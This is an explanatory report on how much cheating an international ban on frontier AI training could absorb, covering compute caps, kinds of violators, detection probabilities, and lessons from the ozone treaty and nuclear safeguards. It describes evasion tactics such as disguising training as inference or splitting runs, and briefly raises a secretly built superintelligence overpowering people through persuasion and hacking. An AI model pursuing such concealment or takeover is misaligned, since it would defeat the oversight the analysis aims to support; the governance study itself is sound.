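# How much noncompliance an international ban on frontier AI development could tolerate

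## What a ban would forbid and what would count as its collapse

An international ban on frontier AI development is a proposed agreement under which states would halt work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or cap it at a fixed level, and check that other states did the same. Most advocates want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, until researchers know how to control it. Any state, company or group that did what the ban forbade would be a violator, whether or not it had joined. A ban would almost certainly have some violators, so its prospects depend on how many it could tolerate, and how large they could be, before it failed.

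No such ban exists as of December 2026. During the year, support grew for a slowdown, in which AI capability keeps rising but at an agreed pace. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment discussion. On September 12 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing does not mean halting training.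 Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Governments have been even less receptive. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call as "fearmongering", although Singer thinks that position may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the United States, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The White House has also taken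 steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

We have to rely on researchers' drafts to see what a real ban might contain. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favors a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty article by article. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and it would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades.

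### Why the proposals regulate chips and training runs

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a ban that forbids dangerous systems by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late if the aim is to keep it from existing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous capabilities are designed to find known dangers and can miss others. Both groups therefore use computing power instead, which Al Ramiah and colleagues describe as an indirect but pragmatic stand-in for risk. Computing power is quantifiable, it bears on what a model can do, and regulators can act on it before training starts.

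A ban would also be easier to monitor because computing power sits in physical objects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could monitor these factories and track the chips that leave them.

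The other source of progress is better training methods, which leave no such trail. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Otherwise, a fixed cap would become less effective over time, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling.

### The units, and the limits in each proposal

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and a ban's training cap is the number above which a run becomes illegal. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a building full of chips.

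The common yardstick for speed is the H100, an AI chip from Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in AI training. Inspectors can then add up chips of different makes by counting a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two H100-equivalents.

Chips run below their rated speed during training because they spend some of the time waiting for data. At about 40% of that speed, one H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or about 1.3 × 10²² a year. A thousand of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues assume 50% and 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 handles twice as fast, so their training runs finish 2.5 times as fast as these.

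Four proposals specify a training cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the figures, including those from *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The table's third column applies the conversion above.

| Proposal | Training cap | H100s that would reach the cap in a month | Point where monitoring or licensing begins |
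|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 1,000 | 10²² FLOP, or any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,000 | none listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1 million | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1 million | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The 10²⁵ figure is the least firmly sourced of these. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the strict cap in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

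Miotti and Aguirre would also cap the speed of any one facility, Miotti at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (roughly 10,000 H100s) and Aguirre at 10²⁰ FLOP/s (roughly 100,000). At 40% use, a facility at Miotti's limit would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would restrict training long before the training cap did. A facility at Aguirre's limit would need between nine and ten months.

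Who could break the ban depends largely on the cap, and the caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a reasonable time takes the resources of a large state or one of the richest companies. Reaching 10²⁴ takes about 1,000 H100s for a month. At the 2025 price MIRI gives (around $500,000 for 16), those chips would cost about $30 million, which many firms could afford.

The advantage of a low cap is that breaking it does less harm. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected systems trained below it with 2025 methods not to be dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. A violator who slightly exceeded the cap would therefore be repeating what others had already done, though newer methods would get more out of the same computing power. Because many of those older models are free to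 download and nobody can recall them, the draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave far fewer possible violators, but it would allow training runs a thousand times larger, closer to those the ban is meant to prevent.

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is the largest group of connected chips that anyone could keep outside a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40% use would need about five years to reach the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP (two years on MIRI's own assumptions), so an owner could hardly break the cap with them. Few individuals own that many. But a single rack-sized server of Nvidia's newer design already exceeds the limit, and Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They leave the limit open to revision and mention 8 as a possibility.

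### Five kinds of noncompliance

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to violate the agreement, someone has to control it. They split the work of compliance into keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, keeping new chips from escaping into unmonitored hands, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. That division follows the chips. If one asks instead who breaks the ban and how, there are five cases:

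- Cheating at declared sites: the operator of a monitored data center trains a forbidden system and passes the work off as something legal, such as answering users' questions with an existing model. An operator might also cut one large run into many small ones that each stay under the cap. Inspectors at least know where these chips are, and if all else fails they can have the power cut.
- Secret projects in party states: a government that has joined the ban conceals an AI effort from inspectors and from other states. The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to locate and declare its own clusters, with foreign inspectors watching, and a government that wanted to hide some could sabotage its own search. Its room for doing so depends on the hidden stock, meaning all the AI chips that inspectors do not know about or do not monitor.
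- Non-parties: a state that never joined breaks no promise when it trains a frontier model, but the model is just as dangerous. Scher and colleagues would deny such states AI chips and the equipment to make them. They estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest country caught up, probably a couple of years.
- Private groups: a company or a band of individuals assembles a cluster without its government's knowledge, perhaps out of chips bought one at a time. The MIRI draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to watch chip sales for this. Such a group would also need rare skills. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon AI lab, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model.
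- Open withdrawal: a party announces that it is leaving and resumes development with the chips and factories it already has. Nobody needs to detect anything, so what matters is the warning time, the interval between learning of a violation and the moment when others can no longer stop it. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the world's chips intact could make that interval short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

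One project can pass through several of these stages. A government might train a model in secret until someone found out, then withdraw from the ban.

The first item on the list has become harder to police since MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues built their rules around training because the AI systems that existed in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. They wrote that if this changed, a ban would also have to control the running of models. In September 2026, Amodei reported that it had changed, with AI advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A government that signed a ban today could therefore violate its purpose without any illegal training runs, by using existing models to develop better methods. MIRI's researchers expect that kind of use to be much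 harder to verify than training.

### Technical failure and political failure

A ban can fail technically, when a violator builds a system the ban forbids, or politically, when other parties stop complying. Either failure can happen without the other, and they depend on different factors.

Technical failure depends mostly on the largest single violator. A training run needs many chips working together on one model, so chips held by rival groups don't combine into a larger run. Suppose 100 groups each hide 16 H100s. Each group working alone would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while one violator with all 1,600 chips would get there in 18 days. Passing the cap would not in itself be technical failure, since nobody knows how far above it dangerous systems begin, but only the large violator could keep going.

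The number of violators still matters. Small violators could share discoveries about methods and pool their chips over the internet. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them. Even without any contact, if 100 independent groups each had a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 10%. The case for watching the biggest violator depends on the chance of success falling steeply as violators get smaller. That seems right while frontier training takes thousands of chips, but the case would be weaker if a few dozen were enough.

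Scher and colleagues do not think a ban on superintelligence could survive even one country building it outside the ban. They note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons outside it.

Political failure depends on what governments see and suspect. A government holds back partly because it believes others are holding back too, and every violation it learns of weakens that belief. Fifty small companies caught with illegal clusters might pose no technical threat and still persuade a government that it is the only one obeying the ban. A well-hidden state project does no political damage to the ban until someone discovers it, and by then it may have finished. The number of violators and their visibility therefore matter more for political failure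 than the size of any one violator.

A ban could fail politically even if no one violated it. Scher and colleagues expect that if the agreement relied on states to volunteer their chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some, and the suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. They also describe leaders weighing the risk that someone else's covert project succeeds against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, a choice a leader could face because of a false rumor.

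Better inspection makes a large secret project less likely to succeed, but it also exposes small violations that would otherwise have troubled nobody. Whether these discoveries damage the ban probably depends on what happens to the violators afterwards.

Some violators are big enough to cause both failures at once. Leicht, discussing the voluntary slowdown that the companies proposed in September, said that if even one major developer defected, the world would still face almost as much risk. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a treaty led by two countries. If either the United States or China left, the other would face the most capable violator in the world and lose its main reason to hold back.

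How much noncompliance a ban can tolerate also depends on how long it has to last. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two of slower progress could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough and plan for decades. A ban that long would give a patient violator time to accumulate chips, and every party would go through several changes of government, each of which could lead it to reconsider.

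## What theory says about how much cheating a treaty can absorb

Some treaties can survive a good deal of cheating because each violation does only a little harm. Others fail the first time a violator succeeds. The economist Scott Barrett made a related distinction in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, which Anomaly (2009) reviewed under the same title. Barrett's subject is global public goods, meaning benefits that reach every country if they reach any, such as clean air or the end of a disease. He sorts them by whose efforts they depend on. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced his scheme in an article applying it to AI:

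| Class | What the outcome depends on | Examples | Is enforcement usually hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by any one country or group | Asteroid defense | No |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Disease eradication | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all countries' efforts | Protecting the ozone layer, limiting climate change | Yes |
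| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Nuclear non-proliferation, test bans | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No |

When a goal depends on countries' aggregate effort, a treaty can tolerate cheating by countries that contribute little. In Anomaly's example, Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much. Polio eradication can't tolerate even that, because it needs every country's cooperation. A ban on AI development is by definition a case of mutual restraint, since it asks countries not to do something, but that category doesn't determine how much harm one country's violation would cause.

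### Cheating on the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required every country to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam and refrigeration, by 2010. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions nevertheless rose from 2013 and stayed high until 2018. Eastern China's emissions grew by about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly 60% of the global increase (plus or minus 40 percentage points). Several lines of evidence pointed to new production rather than leaks from old foam.

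Unreported production had added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of emissions by 2019. At the 1987 peak, the world emitted that much in four to fifteen months. The damage grew in proportion to the tonnage. In the models that Chipperfield and colleagues used, every extra million tonnes delays the recovery of the ozone layer by about three years globally and by four to seven years over Antarctica. The extra emissions therefore delay recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

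Nobody reported the rise publicly until 2018, five years after it began. The treaty could tolerate that delay, but not indefinite cheating. According to an earlier estimate that Chipperfield and colleagues cite, if total emissions had stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year, ozone-destroying chlorine would have returned to its 1980 level about 7 years late in the middle latitudes and 20 years late near the poles.

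Legal use of ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products sets back the ozone layer's recovery more than the illegal production does. The Protocol requires countries to report this use but does not restrict it (Reimann et al., 2026). The resulting emissions could delay recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026). If an AI ban restricted only training, permitted work could likewise do more harm than cheating.

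### Whether AI is more like ozone or polio

Scher and colleagues argue that a ban could not survive even one country building superintelligence, which puts AI in the same category as polio. A ban can tolerate some failed attempts, though, because an attempt that fails, or that other states stop, may do no lasting harm. Unlike a campaign against a disease, a ban also doesn't depend on failed states, because they cannot train a frontier model. Only the countries, companies and groups with enough chips and skill have to hold back.

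There is also a good case for grouping AI with ozone. A model slightly more capable than the ban allows is probably only slightly more dangerous. Violators who improve training methods and share them bring a dangerous system nearer without producing it. If the ban is meant to win time for safety research, a violation that brings the danger forward by three months takes away three months of that time. Even a secretly built superintelligence might need factories, robots and more chips before its owner could overpower anyone, and other states might notice those and intervene. One might object that a treaty should not rely on this, since nobody knows how much such a system could do by persuasion and hacking alone.

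Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, leaves open whether a lead in AI would last. If others could catch up, one violator's success would do limited harm. But if a large enough lead would be permanent and decisive, a treaty could not absorb even one success, and the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring.

AI probably resembles ozone at lower levels of capability and polio above some dangerous level, and nobody knows where that level lies. The gap between that level and the ban's cap is the ban's margin for absorbing violations. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a much wider margin than a cap of 10²⁷, and better training methods narrow both margins. AI Impacts classes the technical work of making superintelligence safe as a "single best effort" problem, like asteroid defense, so a ban might need to hold only until somebody, anywhere, has done that work.

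### When the threat of discovery is enough

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a secret project. Let *p* be the probability that other states detect it, *C* the cost to the government if they do, and *G* its gain if they don't. Obeying the treaty brings neither the gain nor the cost. A government that cheats can expect to gain (1−p)×G and lose p×C, so the threat of discovery deters it when

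p×C > (1−p)×G

which rearranges to p > G/(G+C). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms control treaties in general. The required probability climbs quickly as the prize grows:

| Gain from undetected cheating, relative to the cost of discovery | Detection probability must exceed |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |

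Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that inspections don't need to be perfect, which no system is, as long as cheating is detectable enough and penalized heavily enough to make compliance the better choice. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might put G far above any penalty other states could impose short of war. The table shows how little room for error there is when G is that high.

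Deterrence requires a lower chance of detection once we allow for projects that fail. If success is worth nine times the loss from being caught, but an undetected project has only a 5% chance of succeeding, the expected gain from going undetected is 0.45 times that loss, and the required detection probability drops from 90% to 31%. Anything that makes a secret project less likely to work, such as a shortage of chips, therefore makes it easier to deter.

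Late detection makes deterrence harder. The condition assumes that discovery cancels the gain, but if inspectors find the project only after it has finished, the violator may suffer the penalty and still keep the gain. Deterrence then requires p×C > G, which is impossible when the gain (G) exceeds the penalty (C), even if discovery is certain. For a large gain, p must therefore be the probability of detecting the project while other states can still stop it.

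States can also lower G. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), discussed this for a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. If the United States deployed mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, the Soviet Union would gain less from hiding extra missiles. OTA also suggested keeping factories that could build more weapons if the Soviet Union broke out of the treaty. An AI ban could likewise let states keep the chips and staff they would need to restart quickly, so that a cheater could not expect a long lead. But these reserves would also make it easier for every party to leave. There was less to gain by cheating on the ozone treaty because, as Anomaly notes, CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes.

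False alarms weaken the incentive to comply, since a government that obeys may still be accused. The effect can be small. If an honest state faces a 20% chance of a false alarm that does it half as much harm as being caught cheating, the 90% threshold in the table rises to 91%. Avenhaus finds a more serious problem in the inspectors' incentives. Against a state that always obeys, inspections produce nothing but occasional false alarms, so inspectors are tempted to stop, and once they stop the state can cheat safely. Honest behavior becomes stable again if the inspectors announce a rule in advance and credibly commit to it. A ban that had to last for decades would need that commitment, because after ten years of clean inspections some government would surely question paying for more.

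Violators can also pass off real detections as false alarms. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that a state has less to fear from detection if it can blame a suspicious reading on a malfunction. But if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft proposes testing the equipment for typical errors beforehand and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends by establishing whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate violation.

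### Whether fear would remove the temptation

Some people who think a ban could work doubt that the United States or China would try to cheat. They argue that a government frightened enough to sign would see superintelligence as a threat to itself and would gain nothing by building it. In the notation above, G would be zero or negative, so even weak inspections would be enough.

The reply is that greater fear lowers the limit states agree on but does not remove the temptation to exceed it. Suppose that going one step further in AI brings a state a benefit of 10, and that the added danger amounts to a harm of 5 for each of two states. Acting together, they would stop there, because the total harm equals the benefit. But a state that took the step alone would come out ahead by 5, since it bears only half the harm, and it might also gain an edge over its rival. If both states become more afraid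 and put the harm at 8 each, they will agree on a lower limit, at which the next step is worth 16 and a state that cheats comes out ahead by 8.

This argument works best for small violations, because it shows that a state may gain by slightly exceeding the agreed limit, not that it would gain by racing to superintelligence. The gains from small violations are also small, so a moderate chance of discovery could deter them. If a government thought its own project might kill everyone, the added danger could outweigh any advantage over a rival, and fear alone might deter it.

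I put less weight on fear than its proponents do, because every capable government would have to stay afraid for as long as the ban lasted.

The risk depends on the leader who is least worried about the technology. Suspicion of a rival can also raise G, since a leader who thinks the other side is close to success may fear losing the race more than they fear the technology.

### Many sites and many violators

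A state that wants to hide a large number of chips can spread them over several sites, each harder to notice than a single large one. But every site gives inspectors another chance to discover the violation. If a state runs ten sites and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding each, the probability that all ten stay hidden is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so inspectors find at least one 89% of the time. That is just short of the 90% needed to deter a violator whose gain is nine times what it would lose if discovered. An eleventh site would raise the chance of discovery to 91%.

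The *System overview* draft considers a secretive opponent much easier to defend against than an open one, because a state that needs secrecy has to succeed every time, while an open attacker can fail many times and keep trying. The draft takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call a secretive opponent a "covert adversary".

The 89% figure holds only if discoveries are independent, and they may well not be. If all ten sites used the same method of concealment, and it fooled inspectors either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of finding at least one would be 20%, the same as for a single site. The real chance would probably fall between these two figures. A state would try to repeat whatever had worked before, but ten sites need more guards, technicians and electricians than one, and any of them might talk. Inspectors can make discoveries more independent by using several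 unrelated methods, so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the rest.

By the same arithmetic, a ban is more likely to fail when it has many violators. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of building the forbidden system. The probability that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. To bring the total risk down to 5%, the ban would have to hold each group's chance to about 0.5%.

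Here too, the answer depends on whether the groups' chances of success are independent. If all ten rely on the same untested method, which will work for everyone or for no one, the total risk could be as low as 5%. If they take different approaches, or learn from one another's published results, the risk may be close to 40% or even higher. Catching half the violators at the start would lower a 40% risk to 23%, about as much as halving each one's chance of success, which would lower it to 22%.

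### Detection in time to respond

American officials faced a version of this problem when they had to persuade the Senate that the Soviet Union could not profit by cheating on arms control treaties. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defined "effective verification" during hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. According to Hafemeister in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Nitze meant that if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would detect it early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. American officials have kept to that reading. In testimony published by Iran Watch, one said that the term implies reasonable confidence of timely detection, not a promise to catch every violation.

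The INF Treaty shows how much cheating this standard can excuse. A US government report listed six Soviet violations, including briefly parking missiles outside the sites where they were to be destroyed. Hafemeister judged none of these militarily significant. The Soviet Union had meanwhile destroyed 1,846 missiles. The report also listed a probable violation involving 72 undeclared missiles in Eastern Europe. The United States pressed for their destruction but stayed in the treaty.

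Nitze's standard allows for some cheating when both sides already have thousands of warheads, because a few more change little. An AI ban has no such margin if building one forbidden system is enough to defeat the ban's purpose. A significant violation would then be any project with a real chance of building such a system, and other states would have to find it in time to stop it.

A simple calculation shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of finding a secret project that takes two years. They will find it before it finishes 71% of the time. But if other states need six months to stop it, inspectors must find it in the first 18 months, and the chance of that is 60%. For a project that takes one year, the same six-month requirement lowers the chance from 46% to 26%. A faster project therefore gives inspectors fewer chances to find it and makes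 a larger share of their discoveries come too late. A five-year delay like the one in exposing the CFC-11 emissions would be disastrous under an AI ban if a violator could finish in two years.

In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a requirement that verification also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk to American security. This requirement relates more to political failure, whereas Nitze's standard mainly guards against technical failure.

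Small violations are also the hardest to deter. In a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Krass concluded that verification deters militarily significant secret violations but does little to stop states from stretching limits slightly or interpreting ambiguous terms in their favor. An AI treaty would contain many ambiguous terms. For example, parties could disagree about when further training of an old model counts as training a new one, or which research makes training cheaper.

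### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

More inspection raises the chance of detection, but it also gives away secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarizes, use this conflict between transparency and security to explain why arms control is so rare. A state wants enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting state and is tolerable to the inspected one. The conflict is worst when satellites and other outside methods are not enough and inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

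The more a state stands to gain by cheating on an AI treaty, the more likely detection must be to deter it, and the more access inspectors will want. To check that a training run stayed below a cap, they might ask about the number of chips, the connections between them, the network traffic and the run itself. Daley warns that inspectors could learn from the answers how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which facilities do national security work and how a leading lab organizes its most valuable process. The risk grows over time, because future AI may extract more from stored inspection records than anyone can now.

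Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the ease of inspecting a technology depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian life. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognize from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may be in a factory that holds unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places frontier computing between the two. A training cluster is a big industrial installation that uses a lot of power, but it may also serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

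The terms of a ban could push AI toward either end of this range. If a ban lets large data centers keep running approved models, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. If it shuts those data centers down, any large working cluster is a violation, and inspectors may be able to prove that from the outside. A stricter ban could therefore require less intrusive inspections, though at a much greater economic cost.

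Daley's remedy is "filterability", in which inspection equipment would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what information had been collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls it conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government. Even a good filter would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they learn elsewhere.

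### Who decides what is adequate

No system catches everything, so someone has to decide how much risk of undetected cheating is acceptable. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley recounts it, treats this as a political decision. Technical evidence sets the range of reasonable answers by establishing what instruments can detect, how often they raise false alarms and how much evasion costs, and governments choose within that range. In 1963, for example, Washington's demand for seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Moscow's offer of three did not come from seismologists.

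Politicians can also exploit genuine uncertainty. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban could assume that this would be easy and call any remaining chance of evasion unacceptable, while supporters could stress how hard it was and how much a cheater would risk. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for an acceptable risk of evasion followed from the science. According to the preface to SIPRI's 1985 book, governments also argue about this internally.

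Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret training run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly. Opponents of an agreement could answer every proposal by describing another way to cheat. This dispute also aggravates the fear of espionage. Governments restrict inspectors' access to protect their secrets, the restrictions leave more uncertainty, and critics cite that uncertainty to demand even more intrusive access. Daley is writing about an agreement weaker than a ban, under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but could continue development. The cycle would probably be harder to control under a ban, where an undetected violation could do the other side far more harm.

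Daley recommends that the two sides test verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave. Such tests could settle what the equipment detects and how much information it leaks, but not how much a rival stands to gain from cheating, and the deterrence condition depends on that estimate. A government that thinks a rival would gain 99 times as much from undetected cheating as it would lose if caught needs a 99% chance of detection, while one that thinks the gain and loss are equal can accept 50%. Two such governments could agree on what an inspection system can detect and still disagree about whether to sign.

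## What nuclear safeguards and test bans have caught and missed

Since the 1970s, nuclear inspectors have quantified how much cheating is tolerable. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, five states keep nuclear weapons and all other parties promise not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that promise through safeguards, under which states declare their nuclear material and inspectors count, measure, seal and monitor it with cameras. By the end of 2018 the system covered 721 facilities, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), a history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit.

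### How much missing plutonium matters

The basic unit of nuclear safeguards is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in processing and machining. The threshold is higher for uranium that would need further enrichment, at 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

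The IAEA also sets a deadline for detecting that a significant quantity is missing, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Its estimates of that time assume the worst case, in which the state already has secret workshops, has practiced on dummy material and has built the rest of the bomb.

| Missing material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting the loss |
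|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they also set a target probability of detecting a loss. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA defined a "high" probability as 90% and a "low" one as 20%. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many measurement errors inspectors had to investigate.

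A 90% chance of detection takes much more inspection than a 20% chance. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and the operator has secretly emptied eight. Inspectors who open containers at random must open 25 to have a 90% chance of finding an empty one, but only three for a 20% chance. By the deterrence condition in the previous section, a 90% chance of detection deters any state whose gain from undetected cheating is less than nine times its loss if caught. A 20% chance deters a state only if its gain is less than a quarter of its loss.

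An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the original values in 1977. Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the group called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The main ones are still in use. Cochran argues that the quantities are about eight times too high. His organization estimates that a country with advanced skills could make a one-kiloton bomb from 1 kg of plutonium, and that even one with low skills could make a 20-kiloton bomb from 6 kg.

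He accepts the 7–10 days for making metal parts, since Los Alamos apparently finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he finds it puzzling that the IAEA allows itself a month to notice the loss. Even detection within a few days would leave too little time for diplomacy, because IAEA staff have to report to the agency's board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before anyone applies pressure. Inspectors therefore cannot meet Nitze's standard, detection early enough to respond, when a state already holds bomb material and has prepared everything else.

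Theft is also harder to detect at large plants. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel can never account for all of it exactly, and Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at 0.5–1% of the plutonium processed. For a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that comes to 4–8 kg, up to one significant quantity. A commercial plant ten times as large could lose 40–80 kg a year without anyone being able to tell theft from measurement error. A treaty that permits more of an activity therefore leaves room for more undetected cheating.

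All these numbers apply to material a state has declared. NTI considers the significant quantity irrelevant to undeclared work, because even a few grams used in a secret enrichment experiment would violate the state's safeguards agreement.

### Three programs that inspectors missed

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, yet it ran a secret weapons program for about a decade before anyone exposed it. Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that much of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research center where the agency was inspecting other buildings. An IAEA text of April 1992, which FAS reproduces, lists uranium processing plants at Al Jesira, enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, and weapons facilities at Al Atheer and Al Qaqaa. Iraq had left all of these sites out of its declaration a year earlier. The Institute for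 Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reports that the enrichment program was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

The IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection, but it had no procedures for finding a program with no obvious links to declared sites, and nobody had told it where to look. Intelligence agencies missed the part of Iraq's program that separated uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War. According to the Middle East Policy Council, the agencies assumed they would spot it early because it takes so much space and electricity. They also thought nobody would bother with such an obsolete method.

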